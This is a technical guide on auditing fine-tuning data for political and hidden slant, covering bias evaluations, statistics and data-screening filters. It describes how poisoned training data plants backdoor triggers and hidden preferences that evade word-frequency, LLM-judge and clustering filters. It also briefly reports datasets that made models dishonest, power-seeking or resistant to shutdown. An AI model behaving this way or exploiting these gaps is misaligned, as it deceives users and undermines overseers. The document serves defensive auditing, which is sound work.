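A paired prompt makes the same request twice with the political side swapped, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, covering essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers showed similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. Anthropic has released the test as the *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company was still using the same number of pairs for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

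OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly slanted one for each side, and an emotionally charged one for each side. A GPT-5 judge looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
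- refusing without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among older models, the worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 per cent lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, and it is safer to compare two scores from the same test.

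For an audit, the main weakness of both tests is that their headline scores measure the size of a bias but not its direction. A model that leaned slightly left before training and slightly right afterwards could get the same score both times. The auditor should keep separate scores for the left-wing and right-wing requests.

Pass/fail results can also hide small changes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude judge's grades come from token probabilities, and Anthropic applies a confidence threshold to them. With a threshold of 0.5, a pair whose grade fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would still pass, so an auditor looking for a modest shift needs the grades themselves.

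Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs they both judged for even-handedness, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar exercise. But two judges who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them, so the 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The judges also disagreed systematically, with GPT-5 sometimes passing pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

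Anthropic warns that results from a new run may fall outside an earlier run's confidence interval, so an auditor should run the baseline test at least twice. If two runs of the unchanged model differ by three points, a three-point difference after training isn't evidence of a shift.

Summaries can reveal slant without asking a model to take a side. Suppose the starting model and the trained model each write a 100-word summary of an article that gives five arguments for rent control and five against. The auditor can count which arguments each model keeps, without judging tone. But a faithful summary doesn't rule out a shift, because the trained model might still answer a direct question about rent control quite differently from the starting model.

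### Slant in effort, caveats and tone

A model can avoid stating opinions and still treat the two sides differently. Given the same request about two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms done by Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam, offering a shorter critique with more qualifications. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. (Unlike in a covert value shift, "covert" here means hidden from the person who reads the answer.)

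The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. Models are asked to describe each subject in turn as good, bad, right and wrong, using five request templates, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers. An LLM judge reads both answers in a pair, guided by a catalogue of 38 techniques for treating subjects unequally, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, writing "claimed" for one side and "noted" for the other, or demanding more proof from one side. The judge rates the difference in treatment as none, slight or frequent, and the ratings are averaged into a percentage called Sentiment Consistency.

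The judge rates the helpfulness of each answer separately, because otherwise a model could score well by hedging every answer equally. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts on many of the same models, so the results can be compared.

| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment Consistency | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
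| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The top three models look nearly even-handed on one test and quite slanted on the other. A developer's claim that a model passed a political bias test therefore means little unless the developer says which test was used.

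The helpfulness column reports what Phan and colleagues call Helpfulness Consistency, but this score is an average over all answers and doesn't measure consistency. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 per cent, the same as a model that half-helped both. To detect whether a model helps one side more, an auditor should subtract the average for right-wing subjects from the average for left-wing ones.

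Sentiment Consistency also assumes that both subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment. That is reasonable for Obama and Reagan, but harder to defend for empathy and logic, or for the commentators Hasan Piker and Nick Fuentes. A before-and-after comparison is less affected, because any mismatch between the subjects is the same both times.

The scores also vary with the judge, the wording of the request and the system prompt. Four judges each scored six commercial and open models. GPT-5.5 ranked third for Sentiment Consistency when it judged its own answers, but last when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71 per cent when the request began with "Argue that" and 18 per cent when it began with "Tell me how". Adding Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent and lowered its helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4. A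 change in the judge, wording or system prompt between the baseline and the final test could therefore be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

### Moral stances

Political questionnaires contain moral questions. The Political Compass Test asks about abortion, sex outside marriage and smacking children, and counts many of the answers towards its social score. A similar quiz, 8 Values, has a separate scale from tradition to progress. Psychologists also have questionnaires specifically about morality, such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much considerations like harm, loyalty and purity matter to their judgements. It too has fixed answers, so an auditor should check how much a model's results vary with wording and answer order before relying on them.

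Phan and colleagues used a different kind of moral test, which infers values from choices. The model repeatedly chooses between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups. From these choices, the test estimates an exchange rate r for each group, meaning how much the model values its members' lives relative to those of a reference group. The average distance from equal treatment over k groups is

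(1/k) · Σ |log₁₀ rᵢ|

which is 0 if the model values everyone equally. For race, with white people as the reference group, Qwen3-14B scored 1.58. Since 10^1.58 is about 38, the model typically valued the other groups' lives at about a thirty-eighth of the reference group's.

That alarming figure may depend heavily on one estimate. Phan and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the five groups' logarithms is 0.63, which is what four values of −1.58 and a single 0 would give. The model therefore seems to have valued the four other groups almost equally and only the reference group, white people, differently. If some quirk of wording inflated the estimate for white people, it would distort all four comparisons. An auditor using this test should repeat it with reworded group names and check the spread as well as the distance.

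### Scores that move after neutral training

Even a clear change on a good test might not come from political content in the data. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
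| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Conversation | General chat | Conversations with American voters about politics |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

One study gave every model the Political Compass Test with ten introductions, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition", and eight combinations of sampling settings. The sampling settings made little difference, but the introduction significantly changed the economic score of all four models. Fine-tuning changed between 27 per cent (Falcon) and 60 per cent (Mistral) of answers.

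Training on neutral text shifted the scores significantly in about four fifths of cases, compared with three quarters for political text. In Llama, training on mathematics problems moved the economic score by 3.2 points on its 20-point range, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The tradition scale of 8 Values was only slightly steadier, shifting significantly in 8 of 16 cases after neutral training and 10 of 16 after political training.

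The choice of dataset does seem to matter, although whether the text is about politics doesn't predict a shift. In 25 of 30 comparisons, the neutral and political datasets for the same task left the model with significantly different compass scores. After general chat, 72 per cent of Llama's changed answers moved right, while after political conversations 74 per cent moved left.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on such tests as measures of bias, since reading mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics. Alternatively, fine-tuning may really change how models answer political questions, whatever the subject of the data. Either way, if training on mathematics can move a score by 3.2 points, a three-point move after training on a suspect file is very weak evidence that the file is slanted.

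The direction of a shift can also depend on how precisely the model's weights are stored. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model both at full precision and with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory. Training on film reviews moved the full-precision model's social score 4.1 points in one direction and the rounded model's 3.8 points in the other. An auditor who trains a rounded copy to save money may therefore get the direction of the full-precision model's shift wrong.

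### Control datasets and seeds

To find out how much of a shift comes from the suspected influence, the auditor trains a second copy of the starting model on a control dataset and subtracts:

D = Δ(suspect) − Δ(control)

Both shifts are measured from the same baseline, so it cancels out and D is the difference between the two trained models. Comparing with the baseline still shows how much change users will notice, which can matter even if the suspected influence didn't cause it.

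The right control file depends on what the auditor suspects. If the auditor suspects the arguments in an economics file, the control file should contain answers to the same questions in the same tone, but with balanced arguments. If the same model writes both files, its hidden traits could affect both and cancel out in D. An auditor who suspects the teacher model therefore needs a control file from a different teacher, or from the same teacher without the suspect system prompt.

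One run on each file isn't enough, because training itself is partly random. The seed is the number that sets this randomness, including the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Suppose three runs on the suspect file raise agreement with right-wing statements by 9, 4 and 8 percentage points, and three runs on the control raise it by 3, 1 and −1. The means are 7 and 1, so D is 6 points. The standard error is

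√(7/3 + 4/3) ≈ 1.9

where 7 and 4 are the variances within each set of runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 11.3. An auditor with a single run of each could have found anything from 1 point (4 minus 3) to 10 (9 minus −1). Asking those two models more questions would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

Kamal and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so most of their evidence has this weakness. They did compare three seeds on the scientific papers and judged the results equivalent, but only on summary quality, not on political scores. Even the quality varied for Falcon, whose score for word overlap with the reference summaries was 0.20 with the seed they went on to use, and 0.48 and 0.46 with the other two. Their significance tests also treat the eight sampling settings as separate observations, although these settings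 barely changed the answers. The shifts are real for the models they trained, but some might not recur with a new seed.

### How many answers and how many topics

Suppose a model agrees with right-wing statements 50 per cent of the time, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 55 per cent. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of independent answers needed from each model is

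n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, this gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent takes only about 385, because halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of answers.

Asking one question 1,560 times doesn't meet this requirement. It gives a precise answer about that question and almost no information about the rest of the topic. If each of k questions gets m answers, the effective number of independent answers is roughly

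k · m / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 for no more alike than answers to different questions to 1 for identical. With 50 questions, 32 answers each and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,600 answers are worth about 155. Further repeats hardly help, since the total can never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

Using the same questions before and after training recovers much of the loss. The auditor calculates the change for each question and treats the questions, not the answers, as the sample. If these changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an average change of 5 points takes 7.85 × 20² / 5², or about 126 different questions. Each question still needs several answers, because noisy answers increase that standard deviation. The questions also have to differ in substance, since ten rewordings of one question about rent control count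 as much closer to one question than to ten.

Testing many topics causes a separate problem. If fine-tuning has affected none of 20 topics and the auditor tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This assumes that the tests are independent. When topics move together, false alarms are rarer overall but more likely to come in groups, which can look convincing. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each topic then has to pass at 0.25 per cent, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5 per cent. This requires a larger sample. Detecting the rise from 50 to 55 per cent now takes about 2,970 independent answers per topic instead of 1,560.

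A plan that takes less work is to choose two or three main topics in advance and test only those in full. The auditor can still look through the other topics, but should treat any shift found there as tentative and test it again with new questions and newly trained models. In a study of team names, for example, Terry chose the nine political questions in advance.

### What to fix in advance

The auditor should write down the following before anyone sees the trained model's answers:

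- The smallest shift that would matter, such as 5 points on immigration, since the sample size depends on it.
- The exact questions, the order of the answer options, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A second set of questions should stay unused until there is a lead to confirm.
- The judge, including its version and instructions. It should score the old and new answers together in random order, without labels. If the provider retires the judge, the auditor has to rescore the baseline with the new one.
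- The control dataset, the training settings and the number of seeds, with no run dropped because its result looks odd.
- The main topics, the correction for multiple tests, and the result that would count as a shift.
- The treatment of refusals and unusable answers. Kamal and colleagues discarded a whole test if a model failed to answer one question, which left 2,693 of 2,880. Phan and colleagues counted Claude's refusals as an even split between two policies, and left out Gemini because it refused so often. The even split can create a shift by itself. If a model agrees with right-wing statements 70 per cent of the time and then starts refusing half of them, its score falls to 60 per cent even though the answers it still gives haven't changed. Reporting the refusal rate separately avoids this.

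## How to screen the data before training, and what screening misses

Once the stance tests are fixed, the auditor can decide which examples, or which whole files, to leave out of training. Two numbers describe how well a filter does this. The catch rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Neither is very informative without the other, because a filter that flags 5 per cent of both poisoned and clean examples does no better than picking at random.

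### Records of where the data came from

The easiest check is to ask where each batch came from: who supplied it and when, which model wrote the answers, what system prompt that model had, and how the supplier chose which answers to keep. This doesn't require reading the data. For number lists, other checks are unlikely to help much. *Subliminal Learning* reports that LLM classifiers could not reliably detect the hidden traits, and neither could models that saw the examples in their prompts or researchers who read many of them.

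The teacher model's name can be misleading about which students will pick up its hidden preferences. Preferences hidden in numbers did not pass between GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Anthropic suggests that these two models started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. A shared origin matters much less for prose, because preferences hidden in prose can pass between models from different companies. The most important thing to record for prose is therefore the teacher's system prompt. Using two teachers does not help if both had the same hidden instruction. When Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on an equal mix of answers from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, both given the same instruction, it still named the favoured target in 22 to 44 per cent of its answers, depending on the target.

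Records also let an auditor group files by teacher model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires this grouping. The auditor trains the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and looks for a weight change that all the datasets cause, so the auditor doesn't have to know the hidden trait in advance.

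A dishonest supplier can falsify records. A checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) can show that nobody has altered a file since the supplier signed it off, but not that the file was clean at the time. If the auditor trusts the questions and doubts only the answers, the simplest option may be to have a known model write new answers with no system prompt.

### Filters for words and opinions

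A keyword filter flags any example that contains a listed word. A moderation filter is a classifier that detects categories of content such as hate or violence. Both can catch openly objectionable text but are little use against defensible content with a consistent slant. Graham and colleagues' economics answers passed both kinds of filter, yet training on them still changed the model's views on criminal justice.

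A word-frequency comparison needs no list of suspicious words. It counts every word in the suspect file and in a reference file, and computes

ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / [ f_reference(w) + 1/N ]

where f is the word's share of all the words in a file and N is the number of words in the reference file. The 1/N prevents division by zero. Suppose "distortion" appears 60 times in 40,000 words of suspect economics answers and 9 times in 40,000 words of balanced answers to the same questions. The ratio is 60/(9 + 1) = 6. The auditor sets a threshold that flags few examples in a file known to be clean, then flags every suspect example containing a word above it.

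This could reveal a slant in which the same considerations recur too often. But the result depends heavily on the reference file. If the reference is general web text, "distortion" and "revenue" would both stand out simply because the file being screened is about taxes.

An LLM judge checks each example against a description of the problem. It can detect meanings that no keyword list would cover, such as the politics implied by some of the workplace-advice answers. But its verdict depends on the question it is given. A good judge should flag none of the economics answers when asked whether they express views on crime, but it might flag many when asked whether they favour one side of an economic debate. The auditor should therefore ask about slant on the file's own subject as well as on the subjects that cause concern.

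### Clustering and trained classifiers

A text embedding is like a word vector for a whole passage, so similar passages get similar lists of numbers. Clustering methods use embeddings to find examples that lie apart from the rest. One of them, spectral signatures, finds the direction v in which the embeddings vary most and gives example i the score

[ (hᵢ − h̄) · v ]²

where hᵢ is its embedding and h̄ is the average embedding. The filter then removes the examples with the highest scores. This might catch 50 politically charged workplace answers in a file of 10,000 recipes. If all the examples share the same slant, the average h̄ contains it too, and subtracting the average removes the very thing the auditor is looking for.

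A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell poisoned text from clean text. It can use patterns that nobody could describe. However, a defender rarely has labelled examples of an attack that hasn't been discovered yet.

Data attribution takes even more compute, because it requires training a model on the suspect data first, then using the model's gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three versions of it on lists of numbers that carried a preference for a particular animal. In the best case, a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the top-ranked 30 per cent of the lists produced the full effect, and removing enough of the top-ranked lists pushed the preference below the original model's level. In OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole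 lists made no detectable difference for two of the three animals. Masking individual numbers from the training loss generally worked better than removing whole lists, probably because a few influential numbers are scattered across many lists. All three versions also require the auditor to know which animal to look for.

### A test of the filters on hidden preferences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested several of these filters on the same data. The poisoned examples were short, ordinary answers from a model told to favour Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom or Catholicism, with visible references to the target removed. After applying each filter, they trained four models on the remaining data and asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country".

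They first tested the filters on known attacks. The word-frequency filter and the LLM judge both caught every example of an attack that relied on an odd trigger word, with false alarm rates of 0 and 6 per cent respectively. On data designed to give a model Hitler's persona, versions of both filters with extra information also caught every example. On an attack that used Israeli dishes, the judge caught every example but the word-frequency filter caught none.

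None of these filters flagged even 6 per cent of the new examples.

| Treatment of the data | Poisoned examples removed | Answers naming the target after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary answers | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequencies, compared with clean answers from the same teacher | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| LLM judge that looks for its own suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
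| LLM judge told the target and how the attack works | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every answer by another model | 0% | 36% |

The ranges cover the four targets, and each figure in the last column averages 16 training runs. Models trained on clean answers named the target less than 1 per cent of the time. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the effect. Random removal left a slightly higher rate than no treatment, which suggests that differences of about five points are noise.

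The informed judge caught 1.4 per cent of the poisoned examples for Catholicism. At that rate, it would remove 700 of 50,000 poisoned examples, while deleting a tenth of the file at random would remove 5,000 of them.

The judge flagged some real clues in the pro-British data, including "Tea. Rain." given as two examples of a liquid, and y = mx + c, the usual British way of writing the equation of a straight line. But training on the examples it passed still produced the preference. The word-frequency filter was worse at finding real clues and picked up features such as code formatting.

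Paraphrasing had uneven results. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan 24 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after random removal, but it named the United Kingdom more often (52 per cent, against 36). Paraphrasing changes an answer's wording but mostly keeps its content, and a very short answer leaves little to reword. The paraphraser turned "Spending exceeds revenue" into "Expenditures exceed revenues". It also replaced the British "bin liners" with "trash bags", but kept the teacher's choice of things people forget to buy for a party.

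The catch rates look even worse next to the false alarm rates. The word-frequency filter that used ordinary answers as its reference flagged 3.6 per cent of clean answers and 4.1 to 5.1 per cent of poisoned ones. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8 per cent of clean answers and at most 1.2 per cent of poisoned ones, so an auditor who relied on it would have found the clean file more suspicious. This judge proposes new themes for each file, so it did not apply the same criteria to both.

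Draganov and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini on data filtered by four clustering methods. The model named the target between 30 and 82 per cent of the time, about as often as when examples were removed at random. Every example in these files was poisoned, so methods that search for outliers had no clean majority for comparison, which weakens the result as evidence against clustering. In a separate test of a preference activated by a trigger, half the file was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack.

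The trained classifier had an unrealistic advantage because it was trained on thousands of clean examples and thousands of poisoned ones for each of the four targets. It still chose the correct category out of five only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Removing every example it classified as poisoned eliminated the preference for Stalin but left preferences for the other three targets at 34 to 56 per cent.

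The study has two limits that matter for an audit of political stances. It did not formally test human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, who knew what to look for, but a patient reviewer comparing thousands of answers might see a pattern. The study also mainly measured which favourite a model named, not its positions on political questions.

Filtering may also change the preference instead of removing it. In the group's earlier work, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, models trained on the more heavily filtered Catholic data came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy, and those trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin. An auditor who tests only for the original target could wrongly conclude that the filtering worked.

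### Why the examples look innocent one at a time

As with the selected preference pairs, a small difference between two sets of text can be obvious in the average even when it is invisible in any single example. Suppose an auditor measures some feature of each answer, such as how formal it is, and the scores follow a bell curve in both clean and poisoned data, with the poisoned average a tenth of a standard deviation higher. A filter that flags the most formal 5 per cent of clean answers will flag about 6 per cent of poisoned ones. Changing the threshold doesn't help much, because the two curves overlap almost completely.

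If the averages of 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned answers differ by 0.1 standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is only √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. The difference is about seven times its standard error, far too large to be chance. Training resembles this comparison because it combines evidence from many answers, while a judge that reads one answer at a time has to decide on each with almost no evidence.

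The auditor could also compare averages, but would need a matched clean set and have to know which feature to measure. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), researchers looked for the signal in a model's activations, averaged over 512 lists of numbers with a hidden preference and over 512 control lists. They already had a direction in the activations for each possible preference, and they say they probably would not have identified the signals without those directions.

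A strong model can also read many examples together. In an informal test discussed under *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the attack with the target blacked out, followed by up to 1,000 examples. It identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers gave it less explanation, it got one of three right. These were single attempts, and a few obvious clues remained in the British and Stalin data. Still, the model did better than the judge's catch rates would suggest, and the test costs very little.

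For number lists, an automated search for a prompt that would explain the whole dataset has worked better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that as the share of biased numbers in a file increased, the search began to return prompts containing the animal's name at about the point where student models began to prefer that animal.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

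How good a filter needs to be depends on how much poisoned data a model can absorb without effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Among the training text, they hid documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

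Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered, but raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Draganov and colleagues found the opposite. Gemma-3 developed about as strong a preference for Catholicism when trained on 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones as when trained on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The number of poisoned answers doubled, but their share stayed at 40 per cent.

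The trigger probably explains the difference, although neither study tested this. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it doesn't teach the model to behave normally after it. When a preference has no trigger, every clean answer in the file weakens it. Graham and colleagues' political results also fit this explanation. When they mixed their 200 left-leaning economics answers with an equal number of generic ones, the left-leaning shift fell by about half, and the right-leaning shift fell further. All of these preference and stance experiments used fairly small files, so the pattern may not hold in much larger ones.

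For a triggered attack like the one in pretraining, a filter would have to remove 60 per cent of 250 planted documents to get down to 100, the number at which the attack failed. If the attacker had planted 1,000, the filter would have to remove 90 per cent. The false alarm rate would not change these percentages, but false alarms would remove some clean data.

When the share matters, clean examples that the filter removes by mistake make the problem worse. If a file has a poisoned share s, and the filter has a catch rate c and a false alarm rate f, the share after filtering is

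s(1 − c) / [ s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − f) ]

If 40 per cent of a file is poisoned, screening it with the word filter, which for Catholicism catches 4.1 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly removes 3.6 per cent of clean ones, lowers the poisoned share to 39.9 per cent. The uninformed judge catches 0.3 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly removes 7.8 per cent of clean ones, which raises the share to 41.9 per cent. A filter with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would need to catch 64 per cent of the poisoned examples to halve the share to 20 per cent.

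If every answer in the file came from the poisoned teacher, s stays at 1 however many examples the filter removes. The auditor then has to reject the file, replace the answers, or dilute them with data from a trusted source.

### What to use screening for

Screening is still worth doing against attacks that leave visible traces. Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples contain a known kind of trigger, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 6 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 3,470 examples, of which 2,970 are clean. Only about one flagged example in seven is poisoned, but a few people can review 3,470 short answers much more easily than 50,000.

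Answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, advice and recommendations, deserve more attention than spelling corrections. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions made the model name Catholicism more than half the time, while the rate stayed below 20 per cent with the same number of answers to moderately open questions. An auditor with time to read 500 answers should take most of them from the open-ended questions and mix in unlabelled answers to the same questions from a trusted model. If reviewers can't tell the two sets apart, that is some evidence of the limits of human reading, but not evidence that the file is harmless.

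A screening report should give each filter's catch rate on a known attack, its false alarm rate on matched clean data, and the number of examples it removed. A filter could flag 2 per cent of a nearly clean file or of a completely poisoned one, so the flagged share alone doesn't show how much of the file is poisoned. If a file passes, the trained model still needs testing, because direct questions to the model revealed some of the preferences that the filters had missed.

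## How to forecast what a dataset will teach

A file that passes screening can still shift a model's stances, so the auditor's next task is to estimate its effect before the main training run. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after release, though dropping the dataset before training would have taken very little effort.

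### Previewing the effect with a few examples

The easiest way to forecast a shift is to put some of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and ask it the stance questions. Graham and colleagues drew five question-and-answer pairs at random from a training file and showed them to GPT-4.1 as examples of how it had answered before. They told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic, "not just economics". They repeated this with five different draws and compared the average shift with the shift after fine-tuning on the whole file.

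| Questions about | Right-leaning file, prompting | Right-leaning file, fine-tuning | Left-leaning file, prompting | Left-leaning file, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Criminal justice | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Non-Western politics | +0.03 | −0.26 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Environment | −0.08 | −0.32 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Health | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
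| Average of ten areas outside economics | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.21 |

(These come from a separate round of measurements, so the fine-tuning figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting predicts the direction of the effect but understates its size. This describes the left-leaning file fairly well, since prompting produced about 70 per cent of the eventual shift. With the right-leaning file, prompting predicted the shift on economics but failed on almost every other topic. On criminal justice, it moved the model slightly left, while fine-tuning moved it far to the right.

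One possible reason is that examples in the prompt push GPT-4.1's answers left on this scale regardless of their content. Putting examples from the classical-music file in the prompt moved its criminal justice answers left by 0.19, while fine-tuning on that file moved them right by 0.04. If prompt examples do have this general effect, the good match for the left-leaning economics file is partly luck.

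An auditor can allow for this by also prompting with examples from a control dataset and taking the difference between the two results. Graham and colleagues don't report a preview with the balanced answers, but the left-leaning and right-leaning previews can serve as controls for each other. They are 0.16 apart on average, while the two fine-tuned models are 0.42 apart. So even with any shift common to both previews removed, the preview captured less than two fifths of the effect outside economics.

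Prompting the model with examples from the dataset was worse at predicting the effects of fine-tuning when the slant was in the style. Prompting with the wellness-style food-safety answers raised the model's credulity about health by 0.14, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.49. Changing the format of the examples, such as presenting them as earlier turns in the conversation, made little difference. A hand-written instruction to answer as a free-market economist changed the model's tone more than its opinions.

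Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. One trains GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, which also changes its attitudes to things like being shut down. On average, the fine-tuned model expressed each of 20 attitudes 31.5 per cent of the time, and the preview, which used a model with ten examples in its prompt, gave 27.4 per cent. The averages are close partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The preview's rate was 87 per cent for wanting more power, compared with 51 per cent in the fine-tuned model, and 50 per cent for approving of AI systems that improve themselves, compared with 94 per cent. For a typical attitude, the preview was off by 14 percentage points.

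The other dataset contains insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment. On a 100-point scale where lower means more misaligned, the prompted model averaged 94.2 and the fine-tuned model 87.8. The gap was much wider on the question about the model's wishes, where they scored 98 and 66. Graham and colleagues say that prompting "correctly fails to reproduce broad misalignment", since a prompt can't override a model's safety training. Calling this result correct makes sense if the purpose is to separate the effects of prompting from those of fine-tuning. But prompting failed as a forecast, because an auditor who relied on it would have approved the dataset.

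A negative forecast is therefore worth very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a file will shift the model's views on crime. With the right-leaning economics file, the preview moved at least 0.05 in the right direction in only two of the ten areas that later shifted, a catch rate of 20 per cent. If the false alarm rate is 10 per cent (an invented figure), a preview that shows nothing lowers the auditor's estimate to

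0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

That is almost no change. A clear shift in the preview is much more useful because it gives the auditor a topic to test thoroughly after training. The sensible rule is to use previews to add questions to the final test, but never to remove any.

### Asking a person or a model to predict

An auditor can also give the file to a careful reader and ask what a model would learn from it. Ye and colleagues measured how well this works. They used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, aiming for data that looks ordinary but pushes a model towards one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read 64 of these datasets and predicted a behaviour correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for a leading language model and 50 per cent expected from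 random guessing.

A strong model forecasts better than a colleague and costs less. But a test on which guessing gets half the answers right is far easier than an open forecast, in which the reader has to think of the behaviour unprompted. Ye and colleagues also found that larger models did not reliably predict better, so an auditor can't assume that the newest model will predict best.

The collection of datasets may be more useful than the scores. Each dataset has a known side effect, so an auditor can test a forecasting method on some of them, mixed with ordinary files, to measure its catch rate and false alarm rate before using it on a real file.

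### Recovering the instruction behind the data

If a hidden system prompt shaped the answers in a dataset, an auditor can search for the prompt that best explains them. In September 2026, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduced a method for this search, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which does not require the auditor to specify what to look for.

The search has a sound basis. Let s* be the system prompt that the teacher really had, and s any other prompt. Put s in front of the starting model and measure its loss on the teacher's answers. Averaged over questions x, the loss is

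L(s) = H( p(· | x, s*) ) + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

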